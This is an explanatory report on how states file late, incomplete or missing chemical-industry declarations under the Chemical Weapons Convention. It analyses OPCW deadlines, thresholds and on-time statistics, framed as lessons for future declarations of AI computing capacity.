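# Late, incomplete and missing industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their lessons for declaring computing capacity

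## What states must declare about their chemical industry, and when

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now binds 193 states, known as states parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers it. The Convention also requires each state party to report on its civilian chemical industry and trade, once on joining and then every year. Many states have filed these reports late, in part or not at all. Their record is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some proposals for an international agreement on AI would require similar reports on large stocks of AI chips, data centres and training runs.

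### Why a weapons ban needs reports from factories

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bars a state party from ever developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else to do so. The ban is difficult to apply because Article II defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

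The same chemical can therefore be lawful in one building and a weapon in another. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in inks and plastics additives, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Banning it outright would stop a good deal of ordinary business. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can check whether a plant's equipment, stocks and records match an account the state gave beforehand. Article VI of the Convention, which covers permitted activities, requires states to give that account in what are called Article VI declarations. (Article III requires separate declarations about weapons themselves.) Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the system needs nearly all states to file accurately and on time. If many file late or carelessly, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise"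 of technical non-compliance.

The OPCW has three organs. The Conference is the principal organ, includes all states parties and meets every year. The Executive Council oversees compliance. Its 41 member states are elected for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) is the permanent staff who receive declarations and carry out inspections.

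The Convention binds states, not companies, so each state must designate a National Authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW, and pass whatever domestic law it needs to get information from firms.

### Which sites and chemicals count

An annex to the Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial use, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Another category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals not on any schedule, because much of the equipment in these plants could make other products. The Verification Annex, the part of the treaty with the detailed rules, sets one threshold for declaring a site and another for inspecting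 it.

| Category | A state must declare | Routine inspections can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Every permitted production facility, except laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Sites that produce, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne of a chemical, depending on the chemical | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
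| Schedule 3 | Sites that produce more than 30 tonnes of a chemical | Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or have a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Sites above the 200-tonne total, or with a plant making more than 200 tonnes of one such phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemical |

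A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. In Schedule 2, the 1 kg threshold applies to the incapacitating agent BZ, the 100 kg threshold to the other toxic chemicals in part A of the list, and the 1 tonne threshold to the precursors in part B. A state must declare a Schedule 2 factory if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to in the next one, so a factory that last exceeded it in 2022 still belonged in the declaration its government filed in March 2025. States do not have to list sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons among their other facilities, which exempts much of the oil industry.

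States must also declare national totals each year for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. These totals cover production, imports and exports, as well as processing and consumption for Schedule 2 chemicals. States must break down imports and exports by partner country. A country with no declarable plants can therefore still have something to report if its traders import enough. The amount states have to declare varies widely. Sri Lanka's declaration for 2024 consisted of national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, while Spain filed under every heading that the Secretariat tracks.

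### The deadlines

A new state party must file its initial declaration within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it. That is short, given that the declaration of a Schedule 2 site must include quantities for each of the three previous years. In the OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2002), the Secretariat advised states to pass the necessary laws and identify the companies concerned before the 30 days begin.

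A state with no relevant industry has much less to do. The current guidance, the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), includes a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A state that can truthfully answer no to all of them may submit the checklist as its official initial declaration. Tanzman and Kellman noted that a state with no chemical weapons, weapons factories or chemical industry may never have to file anything else.

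All other states declare every year. The annual declaration on past activities covers the previous calendar year and is due 90 days after that year ends. The annual declaration on anticipated activities is a forecast for the coming year, due 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 facilities and 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites. States don't have to submit forecasts for other chemical production facilities or for aggregate national data. The OPCW Secretariat's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the resulting dates. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives the British filing dates, an example from a well-organised office.

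| Deadline in 2025 | What was due | Year covered | Date the UK filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Past activities: all three schedules, aggregate national data, and the update on other chemical production facilities | 2024 | 18 March |
| 2 October | Anticipated activities at Schedule 1 facilities | 2026 | 20 August |
| 1 November | Anticipated activities at Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites | 2026 | 23 September |

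If a company adds a declarable Schedule 2 or 3 activity after the state has submitted its forecast, the state must declare the activity at least five days before it starts. The rules for Schedule 1 are stricter. A state must declare a new facility 180 days before it opens, and both states must notify the Secretariat 30 days before almost any transfer between them.

A state with nothing to report for a given year may send a nil declaration. Six states, including Armenia, Liechtenstein and the Maldives, did so by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Nil declarations are voluntary, which makes failures to declare hard to count. If a state sends nothing, the Secretariat's records look the same whether it broke its obligations or had none that year.

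### One factory's figures

Harbour Additives, a factory invented for this example, makes an antioxidant for plastics out of thiodiglycol. The chemical is in part B of Schedule 2, so the declaration threshold is 1 tonne. In 2024 the factory imports 20 tonnes of an 80 per cent solution and converts 15 tonnes of that solution into its product.

The company first has to work out what to report. Under the counting rules in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2017), only the chemical itself counts, without the water or the drum, and states give quantities to three figures. The factory's figures are therefore 16.0 tonnes imported and 12.0 tonnes consumed. The 12.0 tonnes count as consumed because the thiodiglycol became a different chemical; if the factory had only diluted it for resale, they would count as processed. A solution of 30 per cent or weaker would not have counted.

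Few companies would report this information unprompted, so reporting starts with a legal duty. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply the information that the government requests and to admit OPCW inspectors. In a country without such a law, the National Authority can do little more than ask companies for the information.

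The National Authority also needs a list of firms so that it knows Harbour Additives exists. The list must extend well beyond chemical manufacturers, because the national totals include imports and exports by traders. The British office contacts about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 only nine of them filed declarations of past Schedule 2 activities and 66 filed them for unscheduled organic chemicals, while 253 supplied figures for the aggregate national data. Most of the work therefore goes into finding and questioning firms that will never be inspected.

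Suppose the list also includes a trader who bought 0.4 tonnes of thiodiglycol from a second country. The National Authority reports national imports of 16.4 tonnes and national consumption of 12.0 tonnes on the form for aggregate national data. A companion form splits the imports by country, with 16.0 tonnes from the first and "<1 tonne" from the second. The rules let a state withhold the exact figure for a partner country when it falls below the threshold. The Authority fills in separate forms for Harbour Additives, giving its name, address, activities, quantities and purposes. It fills in none for the trader, because a business that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical is not a declarable plant site.

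The office should check the figures before sending them. The OPCW lists clerical errors and confusion over units of weight among the causes of faulty trade data, and a misplaced decimal point could move Harbour Additives across a threshold. The Secretariat checks the figures again when it receives them, partly by comparing each state's declared imports with its partners' declared exports. The two often disagree. If the Secretariat cannot tell whether a site is open to inspection because of an error or gap, it asks the state to clarify. It sends a reminder after 60 days without a reply and informs the Executive Council after 90.

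Finally, states must send their declarations securely, because the forms can contain commercial secrets. Under the OPCW's rules, a state must either have an official representative deliver confidential material by hand or send it through the Secure Information Exchange, an encrypted system that the Secretariat opened in 2014. Since 2020 the OPCW has offered states a web application for preparing declarations, which companies can use to send their figures to the National Authority. Britain runs its own online database for firms and sends the finished declarations through the Secure Information Exchange.

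All of this has to happen by 31 March 2025. By 1 November the office must go back to Harbour Additives for a forecast of its thiodiglycol use in 2026, preferably accurate to within three months. Nearly every step takes place inside the country, where the Secretariat cannot see it. The Conference has deliberately let states decide how to collect their data and has agreed rules only on how they report it.

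### How a declaration leads to an inspection

Harbour Additives consumed 12.0 tonnes, which is above the 10-tonne inspection threshold, so declaring the site also makes it subject to routine inspection. If it had consumed 9 tonnes, the state would still have had to declare it, but the Secretariat could not have sent a routine inspection. According to NACWC's *Thresholds*, a guide from India's National Authority, inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but nearer seven for Schedule 3. For sites that exceed 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same.

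A newly declared Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold should receive its first inspection within a year. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They check records of production or consumption against the declaration and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities are lighter, with 120 hours' notice and a limit of 24 hours on site. The Secretariat picks these sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant.

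The Verification Annex also caps the number of these lighter inspections in any one state each year. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 40 such sites can receive at most five a year, and the ceiling of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards. The formula still gives three for a state with no declared sites, but the Secretariat can select only from declared sites, so that state receives none of these inspections.

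A state that declares nothing therefore receives no routine industry inspections, whether it has no chemical industry or a large one that it has failed to report. The Convention's challenge inspections can cover undeclared sites, but another state party must request one and explain its concern about possible non-compliance. The Secretariat cannot start one itself. Britain, which filed everything on time, received five routine inspections in 2025, three of them at plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. A government that had not declared those plants would have received none of those three inspections, and no step in the routine system would have led an inspector to discover the omission.

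A declaration is late if it reaches the Secretariat after the Convention's deadline, and missing if a state owes it but has not filed it. A declaration is incomplete if the state has filed it but omitted or misreported a site, chemical, quantity or transfer that the Convention required it to include.

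## Late declarations: how lateness is counted and what the record shows

Every declaration has a deadline, and the Secretariat records when each one arrives, but the on-time rate also depends on what the Secretariat treats as a declaration and on the day it stops counting. The OPCW has therefore published two on-time rates for declarations covering 2023, 82 per cent and 77 per cent, and both are correct.

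### How the Secretariat counts

The Secretariat reports to the Executive Council twice a year on whether declarations were on time, with one report covering those that arrived by 31 May and the other those that arrived by 31 December. The Council noted the year-end report for 2025 in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

These reports mostly analyse the annual declaration on past activities, which can have seven parts: Schedule 1 facilities, Schedule 1 transfers, plant sites for Schedule 2 and for Schedule 3, national totals for each of those two schedules, and the update on other chemical production facilities. A state can send the parts on different days. The whole declaration counts as on time if one part arrives by the deadline, even if the others come later, according to a footnote in the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely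 Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

The Czech Republic benefited from this rule in 2020. It sent its Schedule 1 information on 6 February, before the 30 March deadline. Everything else, including its Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites and its national totals, arrived on 9 April. The OPCW's year-end *Status Report* (2021) lists the country among those that filed on time.

The OPCW's year-end *Status Report* (2019) gives enough detail on declarations covering 2017 to measure the rule's effect. Ninety states declared something, and 18 of them sent at least part of it late. Three of the 18 had sent another part by the deadline, so the Secretariat counted only 15 states as late and 75 as on time, an on-time rate of 83 per cent. If it had required every part by the deadline, the rate would have been 80 per cent. The rule favours states with a lot to declare, because a state that owes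 seven parts needs to send only one of them on time, the same number as a state that owes only its Schedule 3 totals. The effect is usually small, though, and for 2023 and 2024 no state is on both the on-time and late lists, so the rule did not affect the on-time rate.

The Secretariat also leaves nil declarations out of the rate, which is reasonable because states don't have to send them. Luxembourg's nil declaration for 2024 arrived on 24 November 2025, almost eight months after the deadline, and did not affect the figures.

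A state that warns the Secretariat of a delay still counts as late. Ireland was the only state to give such notice before the deadline for 2023, and it is among that year's 20 late filers. A declaration filed one day after the deadline also counts as late. The 90-day deadline falls on 31 March in most years but on 30 March in leap years such as 2020, so Hungary and Bosnia and Herzegovina were a day late when they filed on 31 March 2020.

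A declaration that arrives on time is also not necessarily a good one. The Secretariat counted Uzbekistan's declaration of its 2024 activities as on time, but it had received the declaration on 5 December 2024, almost four weeks before the year ended. Uzbekistan sent its forecast for 2025 on the same day, more than a month late.

### Why the on-time rate falls as the year goes on

The Secretariat calculates the on-time rate by dividing the number of states that filed on time by the number that have filed at all. After the deadline, each late declaration adds to the second number but not the first, so the rate can only fall.

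Declarations for 2024 were due on 31 March 2025, and 69 states with something to declare met the deadline. Another 14 had filed by 31 May, so the OPCW's mid-year *Status Report* (2025) gave an on-time rate of 69 out of 83, or 83 per cent. Seven more states filed over the following ten months. The OPCW's list of filing dates runs to 31 March 2026, so the rate can be calculated for any day in between.

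| Date of count | On time | Late so far | All filers | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 69 | 0 | 69 | 100% |
| 31 May 2025 | 69 | 14 | 83 | 83% |
| 31 December 2025 | 69 | 20 | 89 | 78% |
| 31 March 2026 | 69 | 21 | 90 | 77% |

The first row is correct but useless as a measure of lateness, because no state can have filed late by the day of the deadline. The rows below it have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The on-time share for 2023 declarations also fell as late ones arrived. The OPCW's mid-year *Status Report* (2024) listed 68 of 83 states as on time, or 82 per cent. By December the figure was 68 of 88, or 77 per cent, because Indonesia, Kuwait, Malta, Oman and Serbia had filed between June and November.

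Within each report, the Secretariat uses the same cut-off for every year, so the rates can be compared fairly. A reader who compares the latest rate from a mid-year report with an earlier rate from a year-end report will see a false improvement of five or six percentage points.

The on-time rate excludes states that never file, however much they owed. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026 and lowered the rate from 78 to 77 per cent. If Kuwait had sent nothing, the rate would have stayed at 78. The rate therefore measures punctuality only among states that eventually file. It would reach 100 per cent in a year when every state that would have filed late sent nothing instead.

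The number of states that met the deadline is often more useful for comparing years, because declarations that arrive later don't change it. But it also falls when a state no longer has anything to declare because its chemical trade or industry has shrunk.

### Late filers from 1997 to 2026

The next table gives the number of states that declared late, by the year in which the chemical activity took place. The 48 late declarations for 2003, for example, were due in early 2004. The figures up to 2023 come from the OPCW's year-end series. The 2024 figure includes Kuwait, which filed after the usual cut-off of 31 December; without Kuwait, the comparable figure is 20.

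| Year | Late | Year | Late | Year | Late | Year | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 | 2004 | 42 | 2011 | 38 | 2018 | 8 |
| 1998 | 20 | 2005 | 26 | 2012 | 39 | 2019 | 28 |
| 1999 | 32 | 2006 | 34 | 2013 | 22 | 2020 | 22 |
| 2000 | 31 | 2007 | 47 | 2014 | 17 | 2021 | 15 |
| 2001 | 36 | 2008 | 34 | 2015 | 14 | 2022 | 17 |
| 2002 | 30 | 2009 | 44 | 2016 | 16 | 2023 | 20 |
| 2003 | 48 | 2010 | 38 | 2017 | 16 | 2024 | 21 |

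From 1999 to 2012, an average of 37 states a year missed the filing deadline, with peaks of 48 for 2003 and 47 for 2007. The number then fell from 39 for 2012 to 22 for 2013, and since then it has averaged about 18, roughly half the earlier level. The Executive Council asked states in November 2007 to file on time, but the largest single drop, the one for 2013, came more than five years later. A later section discusses whether the request caused the fall.

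The number of states filing late rose from a low of 8 for 2018 to 28 for 2019. Declarations for 2019 were due in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic closed government offices, and the OPCW thought the pandemic "may well be a major reason". The delays were longer than usual, with 16 of the 28 states more than 30 days late. Canada, which had warned of a delay, filed on 30 July.

Small changes in the table deserve little weight, because the OPCW has revised its counts by one or two states. An earlier count gave 37 late states for 2012 and 15 for 2017, while the later series gives 39 and 16. The later figures for 2013 and 2014 are also each one higher than before. Given revisions of this size, the rise from 15 late states for 2021 to 20 for 2023 may be the start of a trend or may be chance.

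The number of punctual states gives a clearer picture of the years since the pandemic. All the rates below use a year-end cut-off.

| Year of activity | On time | All filers by 31 December | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 76 | 92 | 83% |
| 2017 | 75 | 90 | 83% |
| 2019 | 57 | 85 | 67% |
| 2022 | 68 | 85 | 80% |
| 2023 | 68 | 88 | 77% |
| 2024 | 69 | 89 | 78% |

The percentage of declarations received on time has risen since 2020, as the OPCW wrote in June 2025, but the rate in 2020 was exceptionally low. Compared with 2016 and 2017, about seven fewer states now meet the deadline, and the rate is several percentage points lower. Part of the difference could come from states that no longer have anything to declare.

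For 2025, 66 states met the deadline of 31 March 2026, three fewer than the year before. Seven states that had been late for 2024, among them Belgium, Jordan and Oman, were on time for 2025. Ten that had been on time for 2024, including Colombia, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, were missing from the 2025 on-time list, though some of them may have had nothing to declare. If the number of late filers for 2025 is similar to that in the three previous years, the final on-time rate will be between 76 and 80 per cent.

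### Why forecasts arrive on time more often

States are more punctual with their forecasts, the annual declarations on anticipated activities. The OPCW counted 39 of 41 states, or 95 per cent, as on time with at least part of their forecast for 2025. The rate was also 95 per cent for 2024 (OPCW, 2024) and 96 per cent for 2019. During the pandemic, 95 per cent were on time with their forecasts for 2021, due in the autumn of 2020, although only 67 per cent had met that spring's deadline for declaring past activities.

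The lenient counting rule raises the on-time rate here too. Finland's Schedule 1 forecast for 2025 was one day late and Iran's was nine days late, but both had sent their other forecasts on time. If the Secretariat had counted only states that sent every part on time, the rate would have been 37 of 41, or 90 per cent. For 2026, three of the 24 states with Schedule 1 forecasts filed them late, as did two of the 37 with forecasts for Schedule 2 or 3 plant sites. Belgium was late with both. Under the Secretariat's usual rule, 37 of 40 states were on time, or 93 per cent.

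A forecast may be easier to produce because it leaves out national trade totals and plants that make unscheduled chemicals. Forecasts also come from a different group of countries. A state must submit one only if it has Schedule 1 facilities or expects declarable work at Schedule 2 or 3 plant sites, and most of the 40 or so states in that position are industrial countries with long experience of the system.

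The OPCW's lists make it possible to roughly separate the two explanations. One way is to check how the 41 states that had filed forecasts for 2025 by the end of 2024 did with their reports on past activities.

| Declarations on past activities | On time among the 41 forecasting states | On time among all other filers |
|---|---|---|
| For 2023 | 37 of 40 (93%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| For 2024 | 38 of 41 (93%) | 31 of 49 (63%) |

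Uzbekistan, one of the 41, filed nothing for 2023. The states that file forecasts are almost as punctual with their reports on past activities, which are harder to prepare. Most of the gap in punctuality between the two documents therefore comes from which states file them. The 95 per cent rate for forecasts is a poor guide to how punctual the wider membership would be if every state had to send one.

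### Who files late, and how late

The Secretariat counts a declaration that is one day late the same as one that is a year late. The 21 late declarations for 2024 included both.

| Delay after 31 March 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | Belgium, Iraq, Ireland, Jordan, Latvia, Singapore |
| 8 to 30 days | Denmark, Lithuania, Oman, Viet Nam |
| 31 to 60 days | Ecuador, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia |
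| 2 to 5 months | Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Indonesia, Myanmar, Serbia |
| More than 7 months | Kuwait, Turkmenistan |

Belgium filed every part of its declaration on 1 April 2025, one day late. The delay seems harmless, because the Secretariat waited only one extra day for a complete account of a substantial chemical industry, including a Schedule 1 facility.

Kuwait's declaration for 2024 was 364 days late. It covered Schedule 2 plant sites as well as national totals and other chemical production facilities. For a year the Secretariat had no Kuwaiti figures for 2024 to compare with the declarations of Kuwait's trading partners, and no current information about those sites for planning an inspection. Kuwait's declaration for 2025 was due the day after the one for 2024 arrived, and Kuwait met that deadline. Its case differs from Belgium's, but both countries appear in the statistics as late for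 one year and on time for the next.

Late declarations vary in content as well as in length of delay. Six of the 21, from Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Kuwait, Serbia and Singapore, covered Schedule 1 facilities or plant sites for scheduled chemicals. Another six, from countries such as Bahrain, Nigeria and Tunisia, contained only national totals. Late totals make it harder to reconcile trade figures, but they don't delay any plant inspections, because these states declared no plants.

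Several of the late filers are rich countries with capable administrations. Denmark's declarations for 2023 and 2024 arrived on 15 April 2024 and 16 April 2025, so its lateness seems more routine than accidental. It had also filed in late June during the pandemic. Singapore was six days late for 2023 and four days late for 2024. Ireland was a month late for 2023 and two days late for 2024. All three missed the deadline for 2025, although Ireland and Singapore told the Secretariat beforehand that they expected difficulties. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia and Kenya filed on time for both 2023 and 2024. They had less to report than these three, but so did many of the states that were late.

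National wealth may affect how long a delay lasts more than whether one occurs. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore all filed for 2024 no more than 16 days late, while most delays of two months or more came from poorer countries. Kuwait and Bahrain are exceptions, so income alone cannot explain the pattern. A later section covers the reasons states give for their delays.

Lateness is also partly a habit. Twelve of the 21 states that were late for 2024 had also been late for 2023. Nine of those twelve were not on the list of states that filed on time for 2025: Azerbaijan, Denmark, Indonesia, Ireland, Lithuania, Myanmar, Serbia, Singapore and Viet Nam. Other states are late in some years but not others. The OPCW found that eight of the 16 states that were late for 2016 filed on time the following year, and attributed this to its meetings with them. Greece, Panama, Sri Lanka, Türkiye and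 the Dominican Republic were late for 2023 but on time for 2024, while seven states that had been on time for 2023 were late for 2024.

### A different denominator: the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international trade in conventional weapons, also requires its members to report their arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. Its secretariat calculates the reporting rate as a share of all the states that owed a report, including any that never reply. In *Status of Reporting*, a presentation from the secretariat, Nijs (2026) counted 70 reports for 2025 from the 115 states that owed one, or 61 per cent.

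Late reports raise this rate because the denominator is fixed. The rate for 2024 was 64 per cent in August 2025 and 69 per cent a year later. Over a longer period, the rate for 2015 has risen from an initial 72 per cent to 87 per cent. Between March and August 2026, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles sent a total of eleven overdue reports, each of which raised the rate for a past year but would have lowered it under the OPCW's method.

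The Arms Trade Treaty's reporting rate still depends on the date of the count. *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, a campaign group that analyses the reports, gave a rate of 68 per cent for 2024, using the group's own cut-off date. The rate counts both punctual and late reports, so the treaty's secretariat also publishes an on-time rate, which was 41 per cent for 2025. With both rates, readers can distinguish states that reported late from states that sent nothing, which they cannot do with the OPCW's single percentage.

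The same method would not fairly measure compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because nil declarations are voluntary. For 2024, 101 of the 193 states parties (52 per cent) sent either a declaration or a nil declaration, and only 76 (39 per cent) did so by the deadline. The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat can calculate a meaningful rate because it knows which states owe a report, but the OPCW Secretariat does not know how many of the 92 states that sent nothing for 2024 owed a declaration.

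## Missing declarations: overdue first filings and unexplained silence

Every state party owes an initial declaration, even if it has no chemical industry, so a missing one is always a breach of the Convention once the 30-day deadline has passed. A missing annual declaration is not necessarily a breach, because a state owes one only if it had something to declare for that year. At the end of 1999 more than a quarter of states had not filed their initial declarations, and by 2025 only Tonga had not. Missing annual declarations are still common, and 92 states sent nothing for 2024.

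### How the backlog of initial declarations grew and cleared

The first deadline fell on 29 May 1997, and only 31 of the 88 member states at the time met it. The table shows the backlog over the next five years, using figures from the OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003). The counts for 1998 and 1999 are calculated from the report's percentages.

| Date | States parties | Had filed | Had filed nothing | Share that had filed |
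|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1997 | 88 | 31 | 57 | 35% |
| 31 December 1997 | 105 | 73 | 32 | 70% |
| 31 December 1998 | 121 | 86 | 35 | 71% |
| 31 December 1999 | 128 | 94 | 34 | 73% |
| 31 December 2000 | 141 | 136 | 5 | 96% |
| 31 December 2001 | 145 | 141 | 4 | 97% |
| 31 December 2002 | 147 | 142 | 5 | 97% |

A few of the states that had filed nothing had joined recently and were still within their 30-day deadline. The backlog barely changed for two years, as 13 states filed and 16 joined in 1998, and eight filed and seven joined in 1999. Then 42 filed in 2000, the year the Secretariat began an assistance project, which a later section examines.

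In June 1998 the Executive Council asked for the names of the states that had not filed. The OPCW's *Status of Initial Declarations and Notifications* (1998) lists 34 of 118 states as having sent nothing by 2 November 1998. Fifteen of them, including Bahrain, Cameroon, Costa Rica and Paraguay, had missed the first deadline and were 17 months late. Eight more had missed deadlines later in 1997. Four were less than three weeks late, and Burundi, also on the list, did not have to file until the following day. Viet Nam had also sent nothing, but its deadline was almost four weeks away and the OPCW left it off the list.

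Some of the 34 had a chemical industry to report, or acquired one later. Iran's declaration was due on 2 January 1998 and was ten months late. For 2024, Iran declared at least one Schedule 1 facility, Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites, and other chemical production facilities. Seven others on the 1998 list declared activities for 2024, including Kuwait, Qatar and Bolivia. Three sent nil declarations, and the remaining 23 sent nothing.

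By the end of 2002 all 34 had filed at least a partial declaration. The five states that still had not filed had all joined later: Mozambique, Nauru, Uganda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Samoa. Mozambique was more than two years overdue, while Samoa had missed its deadline by five weeks and filed the next month.

The 97 per cent rate for 2002 overstates how many states had filed in full, because the Secretariat counted a state as having filed if it had sent either half of its initial declaration, the one on weapons under Article III or the one on industry under Article VI. In November 1998 Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Mongolia, Nepal, Seychelles and Suriname had sent only the weapons half. The United States had declared its weapons and its Schedule 1 facilities but not the rest of its industry, for reasons covered in a later section. By the end of 2002 Mauritius and Mongolia had sent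 the industry half and the United States had completed its declaration, but Côte d'Ivoire, Nepal, Seychelles and Suriname still had not sent theirs. Nine of the states counted as having filed still owed the industry half, so only 133 of 147 states, or 90 per cent, had sent it.

Colombia, one of the nine, now reports national totals for Schedules 2 and 3 and updates its list of other chemical production facilities. Its case shows that a state can be among the last to file and still have something to report.

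### Tonga

AFP's *Pacific island of Tonga joins anti-chemical weapons club* (2003) reported that Tonga would become a member on 28 June 2003, which made its initial declaration due 30 days later, on 28 July. OPCW figures show that Tonga was the only state with an initial declaration outstanding at the end of 2023. It was still the only one on 31 May 2025, when its declaration was almost 22 years late. Tonga is not among the states that had filed annual declarations for 2024 or 2025 by 31 March 2026, but it could still have filed its initial declaration since May 2025, because a state with no declarable activity does not have to file annual ones.

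A country of about 100,000 people may well be able to answer no to every question on the Secretariat's checklist, in which case it has only a single form to submit. Its missing declaration probably has little bearing on chemical weapons, but it suggests that a country can fail to file even when filing is easy.

### What silence can mean

A gap in the annual record is harder to interpret because it can be lawful. In 2003 the OPCW gave three usual reasons why a state that had declared a plant before might send nothing: the plant had closed or stopped the activity, its output had fallen below the declaration threshold, or legal and administrative problems had delayed the declaration. The first two leave the state with nothing to declare about that plant, but the third is a breach. In any state that declares nothing, the National Authority may also not know what the country's companies make and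 import, or the government may know and choose to hide it.

| Possible reason for silence | Does the state owe a declaration? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It has never had a declarable activity | No | An initial declaration with nothing to report, and no large exports to it in its partners' declarations |
| A declared plant has closed or fallen below the threshold | No | A written reply to the Secretariat, backed by company or trade records |
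| The office has the data but has not sent them | Yes | A history of late filing, or a declaration that arrives months later |
| The office does not know what companies are doing | Yes | No law that obliges companies to report, and public information about plants or imports |
| The government is hiding an activity | Yes | Intelligence, or an inspection that another state has requested |

Most of the states that sent no annual declaration for 2001 had probably already reported that they had nothing to declare. Of the 133 states that had filed the industry half of their initial declaration by the end of 2002, 60 had declared something and 73 had reported nothing to declare. Of the same 133, 62 sent an annual declaration for 2001 and 71 did not. The 73 and the 71 need not be the same states, but the numbers are close enough to suggest that most of them are.

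An old answer can go out of date, though. A country may acquire a plant, or a trader may start importing more of a Schedule 3 chemical. Readers can follow each state from one year to the next by comparing the OPCW list for 2023, which runs to the end of 2024, with the one for 2024, which runs to 31 March 2026.

| What the state sent for 2023 | Activities for 2024 | Nil for 2024 | Nothing for 2024 | Total |
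|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared activities | 85 | 0 | 3 | 88 |
| Nil declaration | 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 84 | 91 |
| Total | 90 | 11 | 92 | 193 |

Of the 91 states that had sent nothing for 2023, 84 also sent nothing for 2024. Countries with no relevant industry would produce this pattern, but so would countries whose National Authorities never collect the data.

The five states that went from silence to declaring activities were Nigeria, the Philippines, Seychelles, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The first four reported only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, which a single large import order can change a good deal. Uzbekistan reported Schedule 3 plant sites and other chemical production facilities. It may have crossed the thresholds for the first time in 2024, or it may have failed to send a declaration it owed for 2023. The dates and headings in the lists fit both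 explanations.

Trade partners' declarations can supply some of the missing evidence. If an exporting state declares that it sent 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to a state that has filed no declaration, the importing state was very probably required to declare national totals. This does not work for chemicals that a country makes and uses at home, because no partner has any trade to declare. At the end of 2002, nearly two-thirds of states parties had no declared site that the Secretariat could inspect. The OPCW noted that, in those countries, checking declared data was its only means of verifying that chemical activities were for permitted purposes.

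The Secretariat can also ask states about missing declarations. In 2002 it sent 28 reminders about overdue declarations, 24 about annual declarations and four about initial ones. Only two of these reminders had gone without a written answer for more than 60 days. A reply helps most when the problem is a delay or a plant that has closed. It helps less when the National Authority does not know the answer, and hardly at all when the government is lying.

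### The yearly check on states that stop declaring

The Secretariat does follow up with one group of silent states every year. The OPCW reported that in 2025 the Secretariat contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024, and asked whether those activities were still declarable. It had contacted eight states in the same position the year before.

The OPCW did not name the eight, but its lists show that nine states that had declared activities for 2023 had not yet filed for 2024 on 31 May 2025. Six of the nine were late: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Indonesia, Kuwait, Myanmar and Serbia filed over the next ten months. Kazakhstan, Malta and Syria had filed for neither 2024 nor 2025 by 31 March 2026. For 2023, Kazakhstan had declared plants, while Malta and Syria had declared only national totals.

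The check works only if the state has declared something before. If a country has had an undeclared plant since it joined, the Secretariat has no earlier declaration to compare with this year's silence, so it never sends the letter. It is somewhat perverse that a state has to explain its silence only if it has declared honestly in the past.

The comparison also goes back only one year, at least as the OPCW describes it. The check on declarations for 2025 starts from the states that declared activities for 2024. Kazakhstan, Malta and Syria are not among them, so after one year without a declaration they would drop out of the check unless the Secretariat was still pursuing the earlier enquiry.

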